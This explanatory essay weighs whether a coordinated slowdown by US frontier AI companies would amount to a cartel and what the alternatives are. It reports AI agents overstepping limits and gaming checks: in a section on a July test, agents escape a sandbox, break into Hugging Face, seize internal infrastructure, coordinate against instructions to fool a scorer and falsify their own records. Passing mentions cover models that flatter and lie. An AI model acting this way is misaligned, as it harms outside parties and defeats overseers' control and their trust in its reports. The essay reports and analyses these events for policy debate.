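# Should the United States Ban Frontier AI Development or Let AI Companies Agree to Slow Down?

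## Background: who builds frontier AI and what is feared from it

In 2026 the leading American AI companies proposed to coordinate how fast they improve their most capable models. Supporters call this pacing, or limiting how fast capabilities improve without stopping training altogether. Critics call it a cartel, which is an agreement among competitors to restrict something they would otherwise compete on. Cartels usually restrict price or output, but this one would restrict the rate of improvement. Others want the government to ban or delay certain models by law, whatever the companies agree to. The debate is over frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far, and the handful of firms that can afford to build them.

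### Weights, compute and copying

An AI model of this kind is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its answers. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets outsiders use the model only through its own service, where it can watch for abuse, refuse requests and cut off customers. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. Users can then run the model on their own machines and retrain it to drop its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies.

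Training and running a model both take compute, the computing power of specialized chips that developers buy or rent in data centers. A developer short of compute can save some of it by distillation, which means sending another, usually stronger, model a great many questions and training its own model on the replies. This doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so keeping those weights private does not prevent it. Anthropic has disclosed that the Chinese developer MiniMax drew more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude in one distillation campaign. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, cite this case as a way for followers to catch up. People disagree about whether distillation is theft or ordinary engineering. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quotes a letter from 235 companies that defends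 it as a widely used technique, and a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build better successors, which build better successors in turn. People worry about how fast this could go, because if AI does the research, progress is no longer limited by the number of human researchers, and each generation may arrive sooner than the one before. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the process has started across the industry and has made AI advance drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026. Some of the evidence is public. Willison notes that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own coding tool, that OpenAI used a model to cut the cost of serving its products by 20%, and that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, designed a chip. These examples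 cover parts of the work, but in none of them did a model build its successor from start to finish.

### The companies, and why there are so few

As of December 2026, the strongest AI models available to the public are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Epoch AI, the research institute that compiles the index, is the source of much of the public data on the industry.

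Two more American companies have rejoined the leading group. SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 and later renamed it SpaceXAI (Free Press Journal, *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo*). By August, its model Grok 4.6 scored about the same as one of OpenAI's best models on a closely watched index, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). Meta unveiled Muse Wonder on October 12. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called the new models "true frontier models", but Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, cautioned that independent tests had not yet confirmed the company's figures. Meta had recently published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, but would not say whether it would do the same for Wonder.

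The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot (maker of Kimi), Z.ai (maker of GLM) and MiniMax. Many of their models are open-weight, so disputes in Washington about open weights tend to become disputes about China. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind, with a range of four to 14 months. The newest models in that comparison date from about the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives more recent figures for hacking ability alone, and they show a similar gap. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

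The list is short mostly because frontier models are expensive to train. Their cost is usually measured by the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford, forecast that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, which only the best-funded organizations could afford. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates in constant dollars that put the most expensive run on record as of July 2026 at hundreds of millions, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

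But a company spends less on the final training run than on the experiments, synthetic data, and unreleased models that come before it. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on final runs. Spending has grown greatly since then. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. It also puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion. Meta trained Muse Wonder in a data center of about that capacity.

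Following is much cheaper than leading. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over a year in which it stayed not far behind the leaders, and Z.ai spent $216 million. A follower can read what the leaders publish, study how their models behave, distill them, or be encouraged by knowing that something is possible. Denain and Wu reasoned that a follower should therefore need fewer experiments and devote a larger share of its compute to final training runs, and they checked this against company accounts. MiniMax fit the theory, at 22.6%, but Z.ai's 12.3% was close to OpenAI's share, and Denain and Wu drew no firm conclusion from three companies. Still, the gap in absolute spending is very large, so high costs make it much harder for rivals to match the leaders than to stay six months behind them. Chinese firms are also limited by compute and revenue. Bogaart and colleagues report that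 about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, and China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Three families of risk

The first fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot reliably stop them. Researchers use the word "alignment" for the work of making a model behave as its developers intend, and they call a model "misaligned" when it does not. Some doubt that alignment would be enough. OpenAI's founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in November that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

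A separate fear is misuse, in which the model does what a user asks and the user intends harm. Amodei names cyberattacks and bioterrorism. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser at a cost of about $1,000 each. This is direct evidence that the model can build such attacks, but it does not show that criminals are using models this way or that they could not have built the attacks by other means.

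The third fear is concentrated control, in which very few people decide how the most capable AI is built and used. In the July letter, 235 companies made the commercial case that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, weakens competition and leaves critical technology with a few providers, whose models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Microsoft organized the letter, and Nvidia and Amazon signed it. All three sell chips or computing services to people who run open-weight models, so they have a commercial interest in the argument, though that does not make it wrong. The political version of the fear is that a company or government with far stronger AI than anyone else will use it to dominate the rest. Amodei's warnings about authoritarian states overtaking the United States are an example.

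Most of the dispute over pacing and bans arises because remedies for the first two fears can make the third worse. A law requiring audits and outside evaluators for every advanced model would be a minor expense for a company spending on compute at a rate of $40 billion a year, but it could put a start-up out of business. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made this objection to Amodei's proposals, calling them "regulatory capture", the term for rules shaped to serve the firms they govern, often by raising costs for smaller rivals. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down has a similar defect, because rivals would decide together how fast the industry moves. And if the government restricts open-weight models to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, everyone else depends more heavily on closed models.

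The conflict also runs the other way. When a company publishes the weights of a strong model, no single firm can keep that capability to itself, but nobody can keep it from criminals either. VandeHei and Allen make a similar point in reply to Sacks, writing that safety advocates have long worried about small models precisely because users can download them and remove the guardrails. Some measures at least partly avoid the trade-off. When a company lets outside investigators in and allows them to publish, the public learns something about both loss of control and a secretive company. OpenAI did this in August, after the incident that changed the debate most.

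### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, under weaker safeguards than it applies to its public products. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools. Agents escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, though no person had directed them to. According to OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, but did not affect OpenAI's customers' data.

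OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine what the agents had done. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, over 90% quickly took part. Many had noted in their written reasoning that the activity was out of bounds.

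The agents went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early press accounts said they were stealing answers to the test, but they already had a way to produce answers and expected the scorer to reject any obtained by cheating. OpenAI later explained that its scorer made no such check, so the effort gained the agents nothing. The difficulty of the test seems to have driven much of this behavior. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board.

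OpenAI was slow to notice its role in a breach of Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and the next day OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find out that its agents were responsible until July 20.

The investigators spent six days on site, focused on the week of July 7 to 13, and let OpenAI redact non-public information, though they took no payment and reported no important redactions beyond those they flagged. Within those limits, there is strong evidence that large numbers of agents can coordinate against their instructions, but no evidence that they are hostile to people. When agents tried to falsify records of their own actions, the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues read was always about the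 scorer and never about deceiving humans.

The July incident changed the minds of people who had resisted a slowdown. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but that the incident and recursive self-improvement have changed his mind. He fears that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could within six to 12 months take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That swarm is hypothetical, and the July agents did little economic harm. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports an interview in which Altman described it as the first security incident to have felt visceral, and also reports that Anthropic and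 Meta had disclosed similar escapes.

The public was uneasy too. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it highly important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers, so it is hard to say how much of the unease is about Hugging Face and how much is about jobs. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September poll that found Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. President Trump has opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would gain from it.

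### Main events, June to December 2026

The dates come from OpenAI, Willison, and VandeHei and Allen.

- **June 26:** OpenAI agents gain administrator access to one of the company's internal systems.
- **July 8–21:** OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility on the last of these days.
- **July 24:** Microsoft and other companies, eventually 235, publish their letter in defense of open-weight models.
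- **July 28:** 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support international work on pacing.
- **August 26:** OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports on the break-in.
- **September 12:** Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agrees within hours.
- **September 29:** The leading companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House.
- **November 30:** Amodei asks for binding law, and Altman and Brockman call for shared limits on superintelligence.

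## The slowdown agreement that AI companies have proposed

Employees of the AI companies asked for pacing before their chief executives did. On July 28, a week after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, 1,324 of them petitioned the US government to support international work on pacing. On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei linked to the petition in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and set out a plan that starts with the companies. By Sunday the head of a rival company was calling the plan a cartel. Whether it would be one depends on what the companies would promise one another, and the proposals differ considerably on that.

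### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's two reasons for slowing down are AI's growing part in building its own successors and the break-in. He thinks it would be a mistake to treat the break-in as one company's failure, because milder incidents had happened across the industry, and he wants every frontier company to act as if it had suffered the break-in itself. He thinks researchers would have something to study in the extra time, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, can deceive, cheat and hack. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers use it to work on alignment rather than new products.

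Companies would keep training models in the meantime, but would take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

The first step of the plan is to embed outside evaluators in every frontier company, with access like an employee's. Amodei suggests METR, which helped investigate the July break-in. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) adds that they could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could redact only for security, legal, commercial or third-party confidentiality reasons, and the evaluators could tell the public when a redaction mattered. Anthropic committed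 to this step whether or not anyone followed, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the other frontier companies.

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and notes that bank regulators sometimes station supervisors among a bank's staff. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires it. Karpf also argues that pay will undermine the evaluators' independence. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators who earn a fifth of that for similar work will eventually apply to join the company, while any who earn as much will depend on funders with a stake in it. Karpf expects something like the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

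The July investigation is a partial answer to this. METR took no money from OpenAI and published findings that embarrassed it. But OpenAI chose to invite METR, and a company can withdraw access that it gives voluntarily. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every company. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them among the five principles for legislation in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

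For the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". According to Parekh, Amodei would like regulation to cover every American frontier company, so that none loses business by being careful, with voluntary industry standards alongside it. He prefers checkpoints tied to what a model can do. For example, if a model can break out of a common sandbox (a closed environment for testing software), the developer would have to get the model's alignment certified before releasing it. He considers limits on ingredients, such as training compute or the use of AI in AI research, easier to get around.

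His point about ingredients has some support. OpenAI's final training runs used only about a tenth of its research compute in 2024, so a cap on final runs would have left most of that compute unrestricted. But checkpoints have weaknesses too. The July agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, and a model might try to fool a certification test in the same way. The break-in also happened during a test inside OpenAI, which a rule that applies only before release would not have covered.

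Amodei asks for the government's help with this second step. He writes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that Amodei thinks government mediation would help and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Such a waiver, or exemption, lets competitors make an agreement that competition law might otherwise forbid. Officials would help negotiate the terms in mediation, whereas a waiver on its own would let the companies settle them among themselves.

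Press reports differ on how much the waiver would cover. Stan describes permission for conversations about safety, which companies could use to warn each other about a dangerous behavior. Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026) describes "a narrow waiver" as permission for the major companies to coordinate the slowing of AI development, which could let them decide together how good next year's models will be. Amodei has said that the legally difficult forms of coordination are ones that matter for pacing, which suggests that he wants permission for at least some coordination on slowing development.

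The third step is global. Amodei ranks the possible agreements with China and other authoritarian governments by difficulty. He thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still, and he compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could add a lot of safety. According to Parekh, he thinks a full pause is unlikely any time soon.

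Until there is such an agreement, the size of the American lead over China limits how far the democracies can slow down, as Amodei acknowledges. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips from China and crack down on distillation and the theft of model weights. He hopes to gain a year or two, but Epoch AI put Chinese models only seven months behind on average. Chinese developers learn partly by following the leading companies, so if those companies slowed down, Chinese developers would too, somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much.

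### How the other companies replied

Altman answered the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk said he agreed with Amodei's assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026). Parekh writes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had publicly agreed by that night. Hassabis had his own proposal for an industry standards body for frontier AI, which could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organization.

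All three endorsed the general direction, but OpenAI's promise about evaluators was the only new commitment specific enough for an outsider to check. Altman later explained what he meant by pacing in posts that ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes. He wrote that progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (written arguments that a system is safe enough to use) have significant costs. In his description, a slower pace is a side effect of careful work that a company could accept alone, whereas Amodei's second step would require the companies to set a limit together.

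On Monday, September 14, Altman wrote that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework of safety requirements but did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, on what Information Age describes as AI safety. Altman's view that no exemption was needed is much easier to understand if the companies were comparing test methods and incidents than if they were discussing how fast to improve their models. On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an unlawful agreement to slow down.

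Other executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had objected two days before the essay appeared. Huang has a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown, since companies that do less training buy fewer chips. President Trump called the warnings about AI safety a "hoax".

### The White House Accord

Two weeks later, on September 29, most of these people signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI). Trump signed it with executives of six companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia.

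Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
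- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from everyone involved.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to work out shared safety standards. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text allows for the measures to become law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei told journalists the Accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had accused Amodei of regulatory capture, praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

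The Accord and Amodei's essay both include external auditors, but only the essay includes a limit on the pace of AI development. The signatures are good evidence that nobody read the Accord as a slowdown agreement, because Zuckerberg and Huang had both opposed a slowdown that same month. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more capable and independent.

### What makes an agreement a cartel

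An agreement is a cartel if competitors use it to restrict something they would otherwise compete on. Companies that slow down at the same time without an agreement, perhaps because the same accident frightened all of them, are not a cartel. A contract between Anthropic and METR does not count either, because they are not competitors. Rivals can also promise each other to report crimes to the police without forming a cartel, because that promise restricts nothing that customers buy.

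The definition of a cartel does not depend on the members' motives or on whether the public gains or loses, so someone can call a pact a cartel and still think it worth having. American courts consider further questions before they find an agreement illegal.

The table ranks the main forms of coordination by what they restrict, from the mildest to the most familiar kind of cartel.

| What rivals coordinate | What each company gives up | Example | Cartel? |
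|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Secrecy about a hazard | Telling rivals how agents escaped a test environment | No |
| Common safety tests | Sole choice of how to measure risk | Standards that come out of the Accord's regular meetings | No, if each company decides alone what to do with the results |
| Joint limits on release | The decision to sell a finished model | Amodei's checkpoints, if companies promised them to one another | Yes |
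| Joint limits on capability growth | The decision to build a better model | A shared ceiling on the rate of improvement | Yes |
| Joint limits on price or output | The decision on what to charge or how much to sell | An agreed minimum subscription price | Yes |

The definition covers joint limits on release but not common tests. If Google and OpenAI adopt the same test for hacking ability and both publish their scores, customers can compare their models more easily, and either company can still release a model with a worrying score and take the blame. If they also promise each other not to release any model that scores above a certain level on that test, neither can decide alone to release such a model, and customers who would have bought it have to wait.

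Sharing information can sometimes be harmful. A company that tells its rivals about a dangerous behavior in an unreleased model also tells them roughly how far along the model is. Rivals who know each other's schedules can slow down together without making an agreement. Embedded evaluators could accidentally have the same effect if one organization had staff at several competing companies and was careless about what it repeated. Companies and evaluators can usually avoid this by describing the hazard without revealing the release date.

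Common standards also need careful design, because companies can compete on safety. Amodei describes Anthropic's whole strategy as a "race to the top" on safety. A joint minimum lets a company be safer than its rivals and advertise it, but a joint maximum, under which no company tests more than the others, would restrict that competition and meet the definition of a cartel even if it delayed no model.

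The last two rows could arguably be swapped. Price-fixing is the textbook antitrust offense, but frontier companies compete mainly on how good their models are. A business that needs AI for a certain task might rather pay more for a model that can do it this year than wait two years to get the same model at the old price. If the rows were ranked by loss to customers, a limit on capability growth could easily come last.

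### Three hard cases

By this test the White House Accord is not a cartel. It is an agreement among companies that mostly compete with one another, but they agreed to have controls and auditors, and each may still train and release whatever it likes. A company that gets a bad report from its auditor must fix the problem, but the companies have not agreed to any delay in the meantime. They have also promised to meet regularly. If the standards that come out of those meetings turn into a shared understanding that nobody releases a model before a certain date or above a certain score, the companies will have formed a cartel without signing anything new. A president's signature would not change that under the definition, though it might matter in court.

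A mutual promise to delay training is a cartel. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each promise not to begin training their next models for six months if the other does the same. They compete on capability and have agreed to restrict it, which makes them a cartel even if their fear of a disaster is entirely justified. If Anthropic alone announced a six-month delay and OpenAI happened to follow, there would be no agreement. However, a public offer to "stop if you stop" is close to an agreement, and becomes one when the other company accepts.

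An article in Lawfare quotes Anthropic's observation that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The article points out that these terms, though sensible, also make a pause look like a detailed contract between direct rivals about when to bring products to market. A vague promise is less clearly a cartel, but it is also less useful to anyone who wants a pause. In September the companies' promises were still vague; Altman's first reply, for instance, contained no threshold, date or rate of progress.

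The hardest of the three cases is the joint statement on cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI issued on December 5, 2026. Their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The companies told the government about the weaknesses and said they posed no immediate threat to the public. They wrote in the statement that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause in research, though The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked both companies for one.

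For now, this case belongs with the sharing of safety findings, although two competitors are jointly withholding findings that researchers would like to read and a code-breaking ability that some customers would pay for. Their statement describes what they have done and are doing. The arrangement would amount to a cartel only if each had promised the other to keep the restrictions in place, and a joint announcement is weak evidence of such a promise. Each company also had good reason to act alone, since publishing a method for breaking encryption would do it great harm. Security researchers have long kept flaws quiet until someone can repair them.

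If the two companies had agreed with each other to pause cryptography research, however, they would have restricted capability growth in one field, which is a cartel, though a small one that many people would welcome. If each had separately accepted the agency's request to pause, there would have been no agreement between competitors. In either case, an observer would have seen two companies stop work in the same week.

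### The comparison with OPEC

Critics have compared the plan to OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, whose member governments agree on how much oil to pump. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that one will form, since Zuckerberg does not want to take part and tech executives are used to cutthroat competition. But Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by any other name" the day after Amodei's essay appeared. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, said that the large companies want "cartel-like policy" to protect their models from competition, including from open-weight models.

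Gomez competes with the companies he accuses, so he has an interest in the matter too. Andrew Ferguson, who has no such stake, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. He objects to the companies asking for both new regulations, which he thinks would keep newcomers out, and an exemption from antitrust rules. A careful company might have good reasons to ask for either one, but if the companies got both, the leaders would face less competition from start-ups and from each other.

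Sincere concern about safety is a weak defense of an agreement to slow down, because the agreement could also save the companies money. Their defenders can argue that a safety limit differs from an oil quota in its aim, since OPEC restricts output to hold up the price of oil, whereas Amodei wants time to prevent a catastrophe. His opponents largely accept that he means it. Karpf believes his concern is genuine, though second to his commercial ambitions, and Stan notes that the consumers' lawsuit does not allege that the safety fears are fake. But Anthropic spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute, largely to stay ahead of rivals who are doing the same. If they all eased off together, they could all save money without falling behind one another or raising prices. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

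A better reply is that the limit itself differs from an oil quota. None of Amodei's steps sets a price or a sales quota. An oil quota also applies to every barrel, while a checkpoint holds back only models that have a dangerous ability, and only until their alignment is certified. A company that solved alignment first could release first, so rivals would still compete, partly on alignment. But a uniform speed limit on capabilities would make the most careful company wait as long as the most careless. The reply therefore works fairly well for checkpoints and poorly for a general agreement to improve more slowly.

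Even checkpoints could favor the leading companies if those companies write the test, because they could set a standard that start-ups cannot afford to meet. Gomez objects that a few companies with the same commercial interests would be writing everyone's rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Most of that objection would be met if a government set the test and decided who had passed. The companies would then be obeying a regulation and would not need an agreement with each other.

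## Whether an agreement is needed and whether it would hold

A cartel can be worth having if the alternative is worse, and people who want the AI companies to slow down together think the alternative is a dangerous race. Their argument has four premises:

- Rivalry makes each developer cut its safety work.
- No developer can slow down alone without losing ground.
- Developers that slowed down together would gain time.
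- They would use the time well.

Even if all four are true, members would be tempted to break the agreement, and some companies would never join it.

### Whether rivalry makes developers careless

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) treats the race as a collective action problem, in which the companies would all gain by cooperating but each expects to gain more by defecting. A month of extra testing costs a company a month of sales, while much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. OpenAI took the danger of a race seriously enough to promise in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that came close to human-level AI first.

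Mark Zuckerberg thinks competition instead encourages companies to align their AI. In *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026), he argues that people won't want to use misaligned agents, which gives companies "a strong natural incentive" to align them. He adds that companies face significant legal liability for harm. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) places his view close to that of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants AI companies to "run as fast as they can".

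Amodei agrees with part of this. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect. But he also calls the race to the bottom "very real", and he concedes that a company can best improve others' practices when it is in the lead, where it also speeds up the whole field. His evidence is his own experience, and he has a stake in the argument because it is his reason for Anthropic to exist.

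The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that customers punish misalignment much. In Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* (2026), he gives two examples from OpenAI. GPT-4o flattered its users so heavily that some still demand its return. o3 often lied, but people used it anyway because it was the best reasoner available. He thinks customers want reliability, which has helped Anthropic, but want capability more.

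Customers could at least see those faults and decide to live with them. Hugging Face had no such choice in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked it during an internal OpenAI test. Competition probably rewards safety fairly well when a model's faults hurt its own users, and poorly when they hurt others. Liability could fill some of that gap, and Mowshowitz would make it much stricter. It is also hard to show that competition causes the carelessness. OpenAI may have left its test environment open to the internet because it was in a hurry, or simply by mistake.

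### Whether one company can slow down alone

The employees who petitioned for pacing in July wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each do better by betraying the other, although both would do better if both stayed silent. At Davos in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined, and he replied, "I think so," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*.

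Yet companies have slowed down on their own. Semafor reported that OpenAI stopped training the model involved in the July break-in after it happened. Meta held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safer. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," Zuckerberg wrote, in a post quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead. Chief executives are describing their own sacrifices here, so the sacrifices may be smaller than they sound, but the companies survived them.

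Companies may need an agreement to slow down for the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, but they don't need one to test a model for another three months. A company that fell two years behind would lose most of the customers who want the best model, and with them the money to build its next one. Karpf, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), points out that Amodei, despite his concern, has not delayed Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. A listed company would probably find it even harder to slow down alone.

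### Whether the time would be real and well spent

How much time the companies gain depends on what they slow down. Mowshowitz argues that delaying public releases might not slow development at all, because a company could keep using its best private model for AI research. The delay would also widen the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between that model and the company's best released one. He would instead limit training runs and the compute available to unreleased models. In one version he floats, a company could run an unreleased model only up to a set amount before it had to release it and give the world a chance to react. Companies could probably evade such limits, as Amodei fears, but they could also evade one of his checkpoints at release by keeping the model private.

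Some supporters of a slowdown would still let AI development move faster than it does today. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI and signed the July petition, described a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". No outsider could check whether the companies had slowed down in this sense, because the comparison would be with how fast they might otherwise have become.

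Mowshowitz defends a modest delay with a thought experiment. Suppose that in 2020 someone had offered you models three months behind the frontier in exchange for a much lower risk of catastrophe. He argues that you would have accepted, since you would get the same future three months late. Only someone who expected explosive progress would mind much, and explosive progress is the reason for caution. This argument is persuasive for a three-month delay but less so for a two-year one. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and if AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, a long delay will also mean that people die of diseases AI could have helped cure in time.

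Amodei's point that today's models misbehave in ways worth studying is a good reason to think the time could be useful. But companies might not use it well, and none of their public promises in September set aside a share of compute or staff for alignment. A company that trained less could use the spare chips to serve more customers. Embedded evaluators could count the chips and people working on safety, but would find it harder to judge the quality of the work. Some of the time would also have to go into learning how to pace development, since the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to do it, according to the petition's signers, quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

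### A model of the race

The best-known formal version of the race argument is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In their model, N teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins.

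The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

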